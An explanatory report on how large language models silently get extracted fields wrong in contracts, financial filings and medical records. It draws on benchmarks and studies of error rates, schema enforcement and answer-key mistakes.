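# Silent errors in AI information extraction and how organizations detect them

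## What a silent extraction error is

Information extraction means reading a document and recording chosen facts from it in named fields, such as a contract's value or a patient's date of diagnosis. A schema lists the fields a record must have and the form each value must take. People used to do nearly all extraction by hand. Many organizations now use large language models for it, which are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and load the results into databases of contracts, medical records or financial filings.

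Some of those entries are wrong. A silent error is a wrong, missing or invented value that triggers no warning and looks like a correct entry. Visible failures are easy to notice, because the output is gibberish or the database rejects the record. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on filling schemas from 35 PDF documents, and 103 of the 210 attempts failed visibly, with empty replies, broken syntax or files too long for the provider to accept.

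### One contract, from page to decision

Suppose a manufacturer buys valves under a supply contract that ends on 31 December 2026 but renews for three more years unless the manufacturer gives 90 days' notice. The legal department wants the contract in its database. A realistic schema has a couple of dozen fields. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) used 26, including the parties, the end date, the payment term, the renewal notice period and the total contract value. For each field, they asked for a short answer that other software could use and the passage that supports it.

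Extraction starts when someone scans the signed copy into page images. If two sheets go through the feeder together, or an amendment is in another folder, the facts on the missed pages never enter the system.

Next, software turns the image into text. The traditional tool is optical character recognition (OCR), which identifies the characters on a page. Many newer systems use a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input, and some fill the fields directly from the image. Either tool can misread a digit or drop a row of a price table, and any later step that fills the fields will use the damaged text.

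A language model then fills the fields. The valve contract also lets either party terminate for breach on 30 days' notice. If the model puts 30 in the renewal field, it has copied a real number from the wrong clause.

A program called a format check then compares the record with the schema. Thirty is a whole number in a sensible range, so it passes. The schema can also cause errors. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Structured outputs*, the schema must mark every field as required, and the model returns a value for each one. Developers can permit "null", which explicitly means that there is no value. If they forget to, the model may well invent a renewal period for a contract that has no renewal clause.

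Loading the record into the database can also introduce errors. Software may file the contract under another supplier with a similar name, or put an amount in euros into a column meant for dollars.

Finally, a buyer sorts the contracts by notice deadline and sees 1 December for the valve contract, but the true deadline is 2 October. The buyer opens negotiations in November and learns from the supplier that it is too late, because the contract has already renewed until the end of 2029. This is downstream detection, which means finding an error after the value has been stored or used.

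### Types of error

The valve contract can go wrong in several other ways.

| Type of error | In the contract | In the database |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Total value $1,480,000 | $1,430,000 |
| Omission | Late-delivery penalty of 2% a week | Blank |
| Invention | No cap on liability | Cap of $5,000,000 |
| Value attached to the wrong person or year | Minimum order 10,000 valves in 2025, 12,000 in 2026 | 10,000 for 2026 |
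| Wrong unit or scale | "1,480", in a table of thousands of dollars | $1,480 |
| Outdated value | Payment in 45 days, which an amendment changed to 60 | 45 days |

Researchers have found most of these in real output. In a test from *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026), the transcript of a product meeting gave the target market as "15 to 35 years", but a model returned "25 to 35". That answer looks normal unless someone checks it against the transcript.

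Omissions are just as hard to see, because an absent item leaves no mark. *LLM OCR*, a blog post from LlamaIndex, describes a scanned financial table with forty rows that comes back, neatly formatted, with thirty-eight. LlamaIndex sells document-reading software, so this is an illustration and not a measurement. An omission can also be smaller than a row. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) gives the example of a qualifier that limits the scope of a non-compete clause. If the qualifier is dropped, the clause may be unenforceable without the lawyers ever noticing. Yadav and Gurugubelli also warn about invention, which the technical literature usually calls hallucination. If a model makes up a liability cap and the reviewer misses it, a company may rely on that cap for months.

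Some silent errors attach a real value from the document to the wrong thing. A reviewer who searches the document for the number will find it and may miss the error. *Time as Structure* (2026), an audit of extractions from 41 contracts, describes a twenty-one-day period that was extracted as running from the date of a letter instead of the entry into force.

 The clause counts the days from when the agreement takes effect, and the extractor counted them from the letter.

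Wrong units can also go unnoticed. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), which tests whether models can spot mistakes in financial documents, includes a drinking-water project with a planned duration of "180 hours" instead of the correct 180 calendar days. The mistake is in the document itself, so a faithful extraction would copy it into the database.

### Why the wrong values look right

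A traditional OCR engine compares shapes on the page with known characters and, as LlamaIndex explains, gives each character a confidence score. It might read a smudged amount as "1,4B0.O0" with low scores, and any check for a valid number would reject the result. But older software also produced silent errors, because misreading a 3 as an 8 still gives a valid number.

A vision-language model generates text piece by piece, basing each piece on both the image and what usually follows the text so far. Where the image is unclear, the model can write the usual continuation instead of what is on the page. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, observed this in 175 microfilmed pages from the Uruguayan dictatorship. They told the models to mark unreadable text as illegible. On a patch with no recoverable text, most of the models whose output they show wrote plausible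 words anyway. Different models wrote different words, which suggests the words came from the models' expectations and not from the page. The models also added names to lists and swapped people and countries for others, mostly where the print was clearly legible.

These newer systems still made fewer mistakes overall. On a typical page, the best of them got 1.7% of characters wrong, compared with 11.9% for Tesseract, a widely used traditional program. But this accuracy makes the remaining errors harder to notice, because one changed surname barely affects the character count and the sentence around it still reads well.

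Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested the mechanism more directly in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*. They altered about 5% of the characters in ordinary texts, rendered the texts as clear page images and had 15 systems transcribe them. Given "prbolem", a vision-language model will often return "problem". When the two traditional programs made mistakes on scrambled English words, they never restored the proper word. Vision-language models did so in anywhere from 0% (Gemini 3 Flash) to 59% (olmOCR-2, a model built for reading documents) of their mistakes on such words.

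It is unclear how far this applies to amounts and account numbers. In a follow-up test on single words, one model restored 4.9% of scrambled words but none of those made of random letters, which resemble no real word. An account number is closer to random letters than to "prbolem". But the experiment covered only words, and the Uruguayan pages show that names, at least, can be affected.

Language models also sometimes fail visibly. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) had five models read Ancient Greek and Arabic editions and found endless repetition and text in the wrong script in the output.

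### Correct format, wrong value

A format check can test whether a value is a number or falls within a range, whether a date has the right layout, and whether a required field is present. These tests compare the value with the schema but not with the contract.

Model providers can now enforce the schema while the model generates its output, but OpenAI warns that "Structured Outputs can still contain mistakes." In its *Structured outputs* guide for Gemini models, Google advises developers to prepare for "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect outputs".

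Singh and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since superseded, on 5,000 text records. It followed the schema 99.97% of the time, but only 82.5% of its values matched the right answers. Some of that gap is due to wording, because their scoring counts "United States" as wrong where the answer is "American". Still, enforcing the schema did little to make the values more accurate. When they enforced it for three models working from meeting transcripts, the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

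*Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) describes two stricter checks, which test whether the value appears in the OCR text and whether related amounts add up. The first would catch many invented values. Neither would flag the valve contract's 30 days, because that number is in the contract and there is no sum to test it against.

### Counting errors in fields and documents

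Counting errors requires a reference standard, the set of answers that a study treats as correct. Lincoln and colleagues had at least two lawyers read each contract and a senior lawyer settle disagreements. Reference standards also contain errors. Singh and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 3% in their text records before final corrections.

The simplest measure is the field error rate, the share of extracted fields that are wrong. With a fixed schema, a blank counts as wrong if the document gives a value. Lists also need precision, the share of extracted items that are right, and recall, the share of items in the document that the system extracted correctly. If the valve contract lists 40 prices and the system returns 38, of which 36 are right, precision is 36/38, or about 95%, and recall is 36/40, or 90%.

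Inventions lower precision and omissions lower recall, so a single accuracy figure can hide which error a system tends to make. Yadav and Gurugubelli ran four models over 510 contracts, asking whether each of 41 types of clause was present. Gemini 3 Flash reported a clause in 19.1% of the cases where there was none, and missed 4.5% of the clauses that were there. Llama 3.3 70B invented fewer clauses (7.7%) but missed more (18.0%). Overall accuracy was similar, at 86% for Gemini and 89% for Llama, but a company worried about overlooked obligations would have good reason to prefer Gemini.

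Field error rates also sound better than they are, because people use whole documents. If each field has probability *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that a document with *n* fields has at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a 1% field error rate and 50 fields per document, about 39% of documents contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^50). With the 369 fields that Ferguson and colleagues used for company financial reports, the share is over 97%. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) scores whole documents separately because field scores can stay high while every document contains a few small errors. In the test above, GPT-5.4 got 82.5% of values right but only 48.6% of records entirely right.

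Real errors are rarely independent. A bad scan can spoil many fields in one document, so the same number of errors affects fewer documents. A 1% error rate over 50 fields averages half an error per document. The share of documents affected could range from 1%, if every field in those documents is wrong, to 50%, if no document has more than one error. Independent errors would put the share towards the upper end of that range. If errors are independent, an organization that wants 95% of its 50-field records free of errors needs a field error rate of about 0.1%.

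## Error rates on test documents with known answers

A benchmark is a set of test documents with reference answers and a rule for scoring extracted answers against them. Researchers have built many for extraction, and they are the easiest source of error rates. The scores are hard to compare, because a field can be counted as wrong for a stray comma that stops the whole record from loading or for a debt figure that is off by a factor of a thousand.

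### Failed records and wrong values

In a study published in February 2026, Ferguson and colleagues gave six models a schema of 369 fields and seven reports that companies had filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have newer successors. A complete record runs to about 24,400 tokens, the word fragments in which models write. None of the 42 attempts produced a valid record. In 19 attempts the model returned nothing, and in 20 it put a comma where the format does not allow one.

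An invalid record is a visible failure, so nobody would rely on a number in it. But every field in an invalid record counts as wrong, and the 369-field schema supplies 84% of the benchmark's fields, so the overall score was only 4.6%. That score is almost useless as a guide to silent errors.

The silent errors are in the 107 attempts, on other kinds of document, that did produce valid records. Ferguson and colleagues put accuracy in these at 72.9%, and they warn that the sample leans towards easy cases. Their own counts suggest a figure of 45%, since the models got 844 fields right out of the 1,874 in the schemas for those records. Presumably the higher figure leaves out some fields, such as those for which the document has no value. But 45% is too low, because the scoring can mark a whole list of athletes in a sports table wrong over its structure when most of the individual values are right.

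The ten credit agreements are loan contracts of 97 to 218 pages, with a schema of only 13 fields. Identifiers had to match exactly, amounts had to be within a small margin of the correct value, and another model judged whether free text had the right meaning. Both Claude models failed visibly because Anthropic's service rejected the files as too long. The GPT and Gemini models got between 13% and 19% of fields wrong, and all of these errors were silent because the models returned a valid record every time.

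### Enforcing the format can add wrong values

When Ferguson and colleagues had providers enforce the schema, which should prevent stray commas, the number of valid records fell from 107 to 77, largely because providers rejected some of the schemas as too complex. Accuracy also fell in some cases, with GPT-5's score on the credit agreements dropping from 86.9% to 70.0%.

Tenckhoff and colleagues, also in February 2026, studied the trade-off on a larger scale. GPT-4o wrote 995 office emails for them, such as requests for sick leave or IT support, and the researchers checked the emails by hand. Each had roughly five to ten fields to extract. They tested 22 open models, with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and GPT-4o for comparison. One set-up put the schema and a worked example in the prompt. Another did the same and also enforced the schema. Summed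 over the models, the results were:

| Outcome | Schema in prompt | Schema in prompt and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Failed outputs | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Fully correct records | 7,791 | 7,646 |

Enforcing valid records nearly eliminated visible failures, but wrong values rose by almost half. Part of the increase occurred because outputs that used to fail outright now contain values that can be wrong. Many of those failures came from small Phi-3 models that could barely produce a valid record without enforcement.

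Bookkeeping explains only part of the change. The 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 failed on just one email without enforcement, so enforcement could recover at most one, yet its fully correct records fell from 433 to 364 with enforcement. For GPT-4o, the number of records with at least one error rose from 473 to 555. Missing values also became rarer and wrong values more common, which is worse if a reviewer would notice a blank but not a plausible wrong value.

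The raw counts overstate the problem because they include reworded descriptions as wrong values. The comparison between set-ups is more trustworthy, since the same scoring rule applied to both. Its result conflicts somewhat with the earlier meeting-transcript test, where enforcement barely changed accuracy. The effect of enforcement seems to depend on the model and the schema, so an organization that turns it on should measure its error rate again.

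### Text, scanned pages and meetings

Singh and colleagues compared 21 models in April 2026 on three kinds of source. The best model for each got 83.0% of values right on Wikipedia passages (GLM-4.7), 67.2% on PDF documents (Gemma 4 31B) and 23.7% on meetings (Gemini 2.5 Flash). All the models worked from prepared text rather than images or audio, so misread characters and misheard words do not explain the drop. The meeting transcripts were long, and speakers talked over each other.

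The 23.7% score partly reflects strict scoring rules. A value had to match the reference exactly, and items in a list had to be in the right order. A record in the wrong format scored zero on everything, which happened to 14% of Gemini's meeting records. Partial credit for overlapping words raised the 23.7% score to 46.4%, which is still poor. The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

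Newer models have hardly changed the results. Interfaze's undated *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard* combines the three sources and gives 82.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 79.5% for GPT-5.5 and 78.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. Interfaze sells a competing model and ranks it in the same table. Phi-4, a small model from 2024, also scores 78.7%, although it did not take the meeting test. Phi-4 is unlikely to read as well as Claude Opus 4.7. The test's strict wording rule and the errors in its answer key probably limit how high any model can score, and the models are close to that limit.

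### Scale, period and currency in company filings

Scoring extractions from financial filings involves few disputes about wording, because a number is either right or wrong. Many US filings also contain XBRL, a machine-readable format that labels each figure with its meaning, unit and period. Researchers can check a model's answers against the labeled figures, or give the model the labels to test whether they help.

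Farr, Johnson, Markelevich and Montecinos tested a model on 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023. They asked it for 26 standard accounting measures, according to XBRL International's *With AI, structured data wins the day* (2025). Lugo's *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* (2026) gives overall error rates of 18.24% from plain text, 15.75% from web pages and 9.19% from XBRL. The model made far more errors on figures in the notes to the accounts than on those in the main statements. XBRL US (2025), a group that promotes the XBRL format, lists plain-text error rates of 29.19% and 16.99% respectively.

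About half of the errors were in scale, such as reading thousands of dollars as dollars. XBRL almost eliminated these errors because it stores the full amount in dollars. Invented numbers were rare, at under 2%. Lugo also reports that larger companies had more errors, and that a newer version of Gemini did worse than the older one on some material. The study dates from July 2025, so current models may have lower error rates.

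*Show Your Work* (Nandula, November 2026) found a similar mix of errors. Its test has 1,000 questions about 90 recent filings by 45 large US companies, with answers taken from the companies' XBRL labels. Ten small open models each received three pages per question and had to return the number, its scale, the page and an exact quotation containing the number. An automatic check then tested whether the quotation was on the page and the number was in the quotation. In the basic set-up, the models gave a correct answer with valid evidence for between 17.1% and 82.7% of the questions that had an answer.

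Of 10,000 answers, 944 were silent errors, meaning wrong answers that passed the check. The rate ranged from 36 per 1,000 for the best model, Qwen3.5-9B, to 151 per 1,000 for Phi-4. Of the silent errors, 57% had the right digits but the wrong scale or unit, and another 30% came from the right line but the wrong period or column. In one case, Qwen3.5-9B quoted the correct line of a Bank of America report but picked the wrong one of its four figures. The answer passed the check because the quotation was genuine.

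Some of the scale errors were unavoidable, because 30 of the questions came with a page that did not state the units. Excluding these questions lowers the share of scale and unit errors only from 57% to 54%. Accuracy also depended on where the number appeared, averaging 79.2% across the models for current figures in the main statements but 41.4% for numbers in running text. Nandula also included 125 questions whose answer was not on the pages. Of the ten models' 1,250 responses to these questions, 73 contained an invented answer that passed every check.

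All five ranked models that can reason before answering made fewer silent errors when they did. Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 36 per 1,000 to 16, but its overall accuracy also fell, partly because it sometimes ran out of space before finishing.

Larger and newer models make the same kinds of mistake. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in October 2026 on 540 questions about 2,163 SEC documents. The models searched the collection, quoted the lines they used and wrote short reports. The researchers then ran three checks on each number. The first compared its digits with those in the source, the second asked whether it referred to the right company, item, period and unit, and the third asked whether the cited source was authoritative and supported the claim. These are some of the numbers that passed the first check and failed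 the second:

| What the model confused | Number in the report | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| One firm and its whole group (Point72) | 256 shares | 2,854,645 shares |
| Two kinds of short-term debt (ExxonMobil) | 4,892 | 4,955 |
| First quarter and year end (Microsoft) | 7,832 | 9,227 |
| Dollars and thousands of dollars (JPMorgan) | $0.54 million | $542 |

Of the numbers each model got wrong, between 67.5% and 81.8% were such cases, so simple copying mistakes are now a minor part of the problem. On questions about the total holdings of a group of investment firms, about 91% of the numbers matched a printed figure, but fewer than half referred to the right thing.

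Some of these errors come from the search, not the reading. In a separate trial, Zhu and colleagues found that six standard searches retrieved all the necessary passages for only 57% of the questions. A company that extracts fields from one known document would have less of this problem.

Extracting data from some filings also requires knowledge that is not on the page. Large US investment managers report their holdings every quarter on Form 13F. They gave values in thousands of dollars before 3 January 2023 and have given them in dollars since then. A model that sees only a row of the table cannot tell which unit applies. Amended filings can also cause errors, because some replace the earlier rows and others only add new ones. A system that treats the two alike will either lose holdings or keep outdated ones.

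Currency errors get less attention. *Fin-RATE* (2026), another benchmark built on SEC filings, groups incorrect currency references with wrong units. Large US companies report almost entirely in dollars, so tests on their filings are a weak guide to currency errors at a company that receives invoices in euros, yen and pounds.

### The right field from the wrong document

A company's financial statements look much the same from year to year, as do successive versions of a contract, so it is easy to take a value from the wrong document. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) describes a test that Ben Faircloth of the AI company Seekr published in November 2026. Two older open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, answered 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements.

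Given only the correct statement, Llama answered 95.0% of the questions correctly and Qwen 92.5%. When Faircloth added similar statements from other years alongside the correct one, accuracy fell to 85.0% for Llama and 87.5% for Qwen. The size of the effect is very uncertain because these drops represent only eight more wrong answers for Llama and four more for Qwen. When the models had to rely on a search through all the statements, accuracy on the questions they answered was only 37.1% for Llama and 30.4% for Qwen, mostly because the search returned statements from the wrong year.

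This suggests that how documents reach the model can matter more than how well it reads them. Most of this error disappears if software gives the model one file at a time and tracks which file it is, but a system that searches a shared folder doesn't have this protection.

Accuracy scores can miss errors in where a system found its answer. Mansouri, Saad and colleagues (2026) point out in *FinRank* that a numerically correct answer can rest on the wrong evidence, because similar facts recur across sections, years and companies. For example, if a payment term is 45 days in both the old contract and the new one, a system that reads the old contract will be marked correct, but it will give the wrong answer as soon as the term changes.

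### Contracts

The Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD) is a standard test set for legal extraction. It consists of just over 500 contracts in which legal experts marked 41 types of clause, such as governing law and limits on liability. Yadav and Gurugubelli's comparison of invented and missed clauses, described earlier, also covered 41 types.

*Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (Han and Jalagam, 2025) compares results on this public test with results on a company's own files. Han and Jalagam work at Box, which sells document storage and management software. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 and is low if either is low. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.82 on eight of the simpler CUAD fields, including the parties, the dates and the governing law. With the same method, it scored 0.43 on Box's internal set of lease contracts.

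The two tests are not equally hard. The leases had more than 40 fields, and the researchers had used CUAD to train the part of their system that selects relevant passages. But a company that buys a product because of its CUAD score is in the same situation. The model is old, and scores would surely be higher now, but there is no reason to expect the gap to disappear.

Much of the difficulty on CUAD was finding the right passage. When Han and Jalagam used the correct answers to select the passages, Gemini's score rose from 0.82 to 0.90. The remaining shortfall came from misreading the right text or from faults in the answer key.

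### Errors in the answer keys

The known answers are themselves sometimes wrong. Han and Jalagam asked their models to reason step by step, and the explanations exposed labelling errors in both CUAD and the Box leases. In *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, Goh and Mueller (2025) say that every public benchmark they examined was full of wrong and inconsistent answers, including one on lease contracts and one on financial news. In the financial set, annotators had marked a type of item in some texts but not in equivalent ones.

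Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, which sells software for detecting such errors and used it for this study. Their article shows examples but gives no error rate for any of the benchmarks, so their claim that the benchmarks are "riddled" with errors is hard to assess. The general complaint is believable because independent teams have found errors in their own answer keys.

Key errors matter more as models improve. Suppose a model gets a share *e* of fields wrong and the key gets a share *k* wrong, independently. The two agree only when both are right, apart from rare cases where they make the same mistake, so the measured error rate is about

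1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *k*)

If an answer key has a 3% error rate, a model with a true error rate of 20% has a measured error rate of 22.4%, which is close enough. For a model with a true error rate of 1%, the measured rate is 4.0%, and three quarters of the apparent errors are mistakes in the key. Evaluators cannot use such a benchmark to distinguish a model with a 1% error rate from one with a 0.5% error rate.

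In December 2025 Goh and Mueller released four benchmarks with corrected keys. Their results for two leading models of the time were:

| Documents | GPT-5: fields right | GPT-5: records fully right | Gemini 3 Pro: fields right | Gemini 3 Pro: records fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data tables | 95.6% | 76% | 96.4% | 77% |
| Insurance claims | 76.7% | 30% | 77.5% | 30% |
| Financial texts | 94.9% | 70% | 93.5% | 62.4% |
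| Personal information | 97.9% | 46% | 97.9% | 44% |

The gap between field accuracy and record accuracy follows the pattern described earlier. The data tables have seven fields each, so independent errors would leave 73% of GPT-5's records fully correct, and the actual figure was 76%. The personal-information test has 56 categories. If each category is a field in every record, independent errors would leave 30% of records fully correct. The actual figure was 46%, so the errors probably cluster in difficult texts.

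Correcting an answer key can introduce bias. Goh and Mueller used leading models to help find mistakes in the key. If a model's answer contains the same misreading as the key, nobody will flag the error, and the model's score will be too high.

Building the key from companies' own labels avoids this, but someone still has to write the questions. Nandula had an AI assistant review samples of 100. The assistant judged all the key values correct but rejected 13, 24 and 4 questions in the first three rounds for unclear wording. Zhu and colleagues had a second programmer rebuild their key from the written rules, and 443 of 444 sampled answers matched. But 194 of the 216 rules were the researchers' own choices, and other reasonable choices would have produced different answers. An organization makes the same kind of choice when it defines what "total contract value" includes, and a model that follows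 a different convention will be marked wrong even if it read the document correctly.

### What benchmarks leave out

The drop from 0.82 to 0.43 at Box shows that none of these rates can be assumed to hold for an organization's own documents. Benchmark documents also tend to be cleaner than real ones. Tenckhoff and colleagues removed scenarios in which the email and the answer did not match, and Goh and Mueller dropped fields that they considered ambiguous. Both decisions make the test of models fairer, but real archives contain many ambiguous fields that somebody still has to fill in. Medicine has gone furthest in measuring errors on an institution's own records, usually by comparing the AI's output with that of trained staff.

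Test sets mostly lack rare cases, even though unusual clauses are often the reason for reviewing contracts. A clause that appears in one contract in a thousand has a 61% chance of being absent from a test set of 500 contracts (0.999^500). If it does appear, it will probably appear only once, which is too few times to estimate an error rate.

Most scoring rules give every field the same weight. In the October 2026 test, the ExxonMobil figure was about 1% too low and the JPMorgan figure was roughly a thousand times too high, and each counted as one error. A missed renewal date in the valve contract would count the same as a misspelled street name in the supplier's address.

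## Error rates measured against human abstractors in medicine

A cancer registry collects each patient's date of diagnosis, stage and first treatment. People called abstractors find these facts in pathology reports, operation notes and letters. Researchers can have an AI extract the same fields from the same records and compare its answers with the abstractors'.

Studies that compare AI with human abstractors need a reference standard, and they build it in different ways. The simplest is to treat whatever staff entered in the database as correct and count every difference as an AI error. In a more careful design, two people extract each field independently and a senior doctor settles their disagreements. Some researchers then have experts review the fields where the AI differs from this reference, without telling the experts which answer came from the AI.

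### How often people get it wrong

*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 93 papers from 1978 to 2008 that measured errors in research databases. People who abstracted medical records got 6.57% of fields wrong on average, with individual results ranging from 0.7% to 27.8%. People who typed values into a computer once, without a second entry to compare, got 0.29% wrong. So most human errors seem to come from finding and interpreting the right passage, which is the work that AI takes over.

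Error rates look higher in systematic reviews, which collect the published studies on a question and combine their results. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* cites a check of 201 such reviews, in which 1,762 of 10,386 extracted data points (17%) were wrong. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, the plan for a trial, cites an estimate of about 30% for one person working alone, counting even small discrepancies. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes a statistician's check of 42 reviews, half of which contained errors, including basic ones such as confusing standard deviations with standard errors.

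These studies differ in how errors were counted, and many are old. Still, an AI that gets 5% of fields wrong may well be more accurate than the human abstractors it replaces.

### How AI compares with the abstractors

AI models can now match medical specialists at extracting answers to simple questions from patient notes. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Chen, Maddali and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with three specialists, using one note from each of 100 patients at Stanford's clinic for interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. The models and specialists answered ten yes/no questions about each note, such as whether the patient had ever been hospitalized for a breathing problem. The specialists answered separately, then agreed on a reference set of answers. Against that reference, they averaged 96.2% and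 the best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 97.5%. Seven of the 12 models were statistically indistinguishable from the specialists. If anything, the comparison favored the specialists, since they had written the reference themselves. The specialists' errors came from overlooking facts buried in long notes or forgetting one of the rules attached to a question.

*Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* (Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy depended on the question. Medical students and doctors in Basel coded 300 German radiology reports, with two people coding each report and a senior oncologist settling disagreements. In judging whether the cancer had spread to each part of the body, people were right 98.4% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 97.6%. In judging whether the cancer was responding to treatment, stable or growing, people were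 right 86.0% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 78.3%, and the other four models did worse. People also found this second question hard, and the two coders gave the same answer only 76.2% of the time.

Two other studies report larger gaps. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to fill in up to 61 fields for each of 100 prostate cancer patients in Tübingen. The model is small enough to run inside a hospital's own network. For the first 90 patients, 83.6% of its answers matched the routine database. For the last ten, a medical physicist first checked the routine entries against the notes and changed about 7.5% of them. The model matched 83.8% of the corrected values, so it disagreed with them about twice as often as the staff's original entries did.

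There were three kinds of mismatch. In 8.6% of fields the model gave a different value from the reference, and in 2% it returned "unknown" although the reference had a value. In the remaining mismatches, about 5.5% of fields, it supplied a value where the reference had none.

In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared data extraction by surgeons and by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using breast cancer records from five Korean hospitals. Four surgeons checked 18 fields for 50 patients in the AI group and 50 in the manual group. They judged 817 of the AI's 900 values correct (90.8%) and all 900 of the manual ones.

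A perfect manual score is hard to believe given Garza and colleagues' error rate of 6.57%, which would mean about 59 errors in 900 fields. The manual reviewers also left the lymph-node field blank for 21.5% of their patients, compared with 8.8% for the AI. They recorded 11 deaths among 1,366 patients, while the AI recorded 41 among 1,734, even though the manual follow-up ran three months longer. The reviewers may have missed deaths, the AI may have invented some, or the death rates may have differed between the two groups. The study can't establish which, because the groups were different patients, the AI read an extract instead of the full record, and nobody confirmed the extra deaths.

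Extraction from published studies is harder still, at least for the tools tested so far. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (health economics and outcomes research), Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026) repeated a review on the economic burden of advanced pancreatic cancer with a commercial AI tool. On average, 72.9% of the tool's extractions were correct, 13.4% were incorrect, 7.9% were missing and most of the rest were incomplete. None of the extracted data was invented, which the researchers attributed to the tool using only the supplied PDFs. They compared its output with the human-only version of the same review, so any mistakes in that version count against the AI.

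Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, got better results from newer models on eight studies of repeat knee surgery in children and teenagers. They counted 6.5% of 384 fields as wrong for GPT-5.2 and 5.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. Another 8% to 10% were incomplete, often because a minor detail was missing.

These two models date from late 2025 and are among the newest in this literature. Medical studies take a long time to publish, and hospitals often prefer small models they can run on site so that patient data stays there. The best current systems therefore probably have lower error rates than those reported in this section, although they may well have trouble with the same fields.

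### Fields that fail most

Error rates for dates can be very high. In Tübingen, Llama matched the database on 98% of planned treatment start dates but on only 17% of the dates for one fitness score, which doctors record at several visits. Notes often mention the same event more than once, sometimes with different dates, and abbreviate dates ("08/22"). The date of a score is also ambiguous because it could be the date of the visit, the assessment or the letter, whereas a start date has one obvious meaning.

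Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, ran five models on the records of 5,939 patients in North Carolina and compared eight fields with the entries of certified registrars. The best models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the registrars' exact date of diagnosis or first treatment about 55% of the time, and about 85% of their dates were within 30 days of the registrars' dates. Fuchs and colleagues suspect that many dates appear only in the data attached to a report and not in its text.

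Some of these failures were visible, because Claude and the two gpt-oss models typically gave only a month or a year when they couldn't establish the exact day, and the scoring rejected those answers as invalid. The two smaller models were more likely to guess, which risks a silent error. The test was also easier than real work in one respect. To keep the files short, the researchers gave the models only reports from around the registry's date of diagnosis, and a hospital abstracting a new patient wouldn't have that date.

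Findings that a note records as absent or only implies are another common source of error. Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026), in *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, asked GPT-5.2 which of 17 kinds of symptom appeared in each of 100 notes. The model missed fewer symptoms than either human reader but reported more that were not in the reference. Its recall averaged 92% and its precision 73% across the 17 categories. The researchers reviewed the extra symptoms and found none that were clearly invented. The model had listed symptoms that the note recorded as absent or resolved, treated old problems as current, and inferred symptoms from the patient's drugs. Some of the extra symptoms were probably real ones that both human readers had missed.

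Inferring a condition from a medication is sometimes correct. *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* (de Jesus, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) describes a note from a Brazilian hospital that reads "nega DM" (denies diabetes). The same note lists metformin, a diabetes drug, and a long-term blood sugar reading of 7%, which is in the diabetic range. Three of the five models tested answered that the patient had diabetes, and the researchers scored that as correct. Hier and colleagues treated inference from medication as a mistake. As with "total contract value", the hospital has to choose a convention and write it into the instructions.

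Notes also contain contradictions. Among Chen and colleagues' ten questions, models generally scored lowest on whether breathing symptoms had worsened, mostly between 80% and 90%. Several notes recorded more coughing in the history but "clinically stable" in the assessment, often because a doctor had copied text from an earlier visit. The specialists disagreed more on this question too.

Facts spread over several events cause omissions. In the Korean study, 260 of the AI group's patients had more than one operation, and the AI failed to combine the information in 122 of these cases (47%). It typically recorded one operation as if it were the only one.

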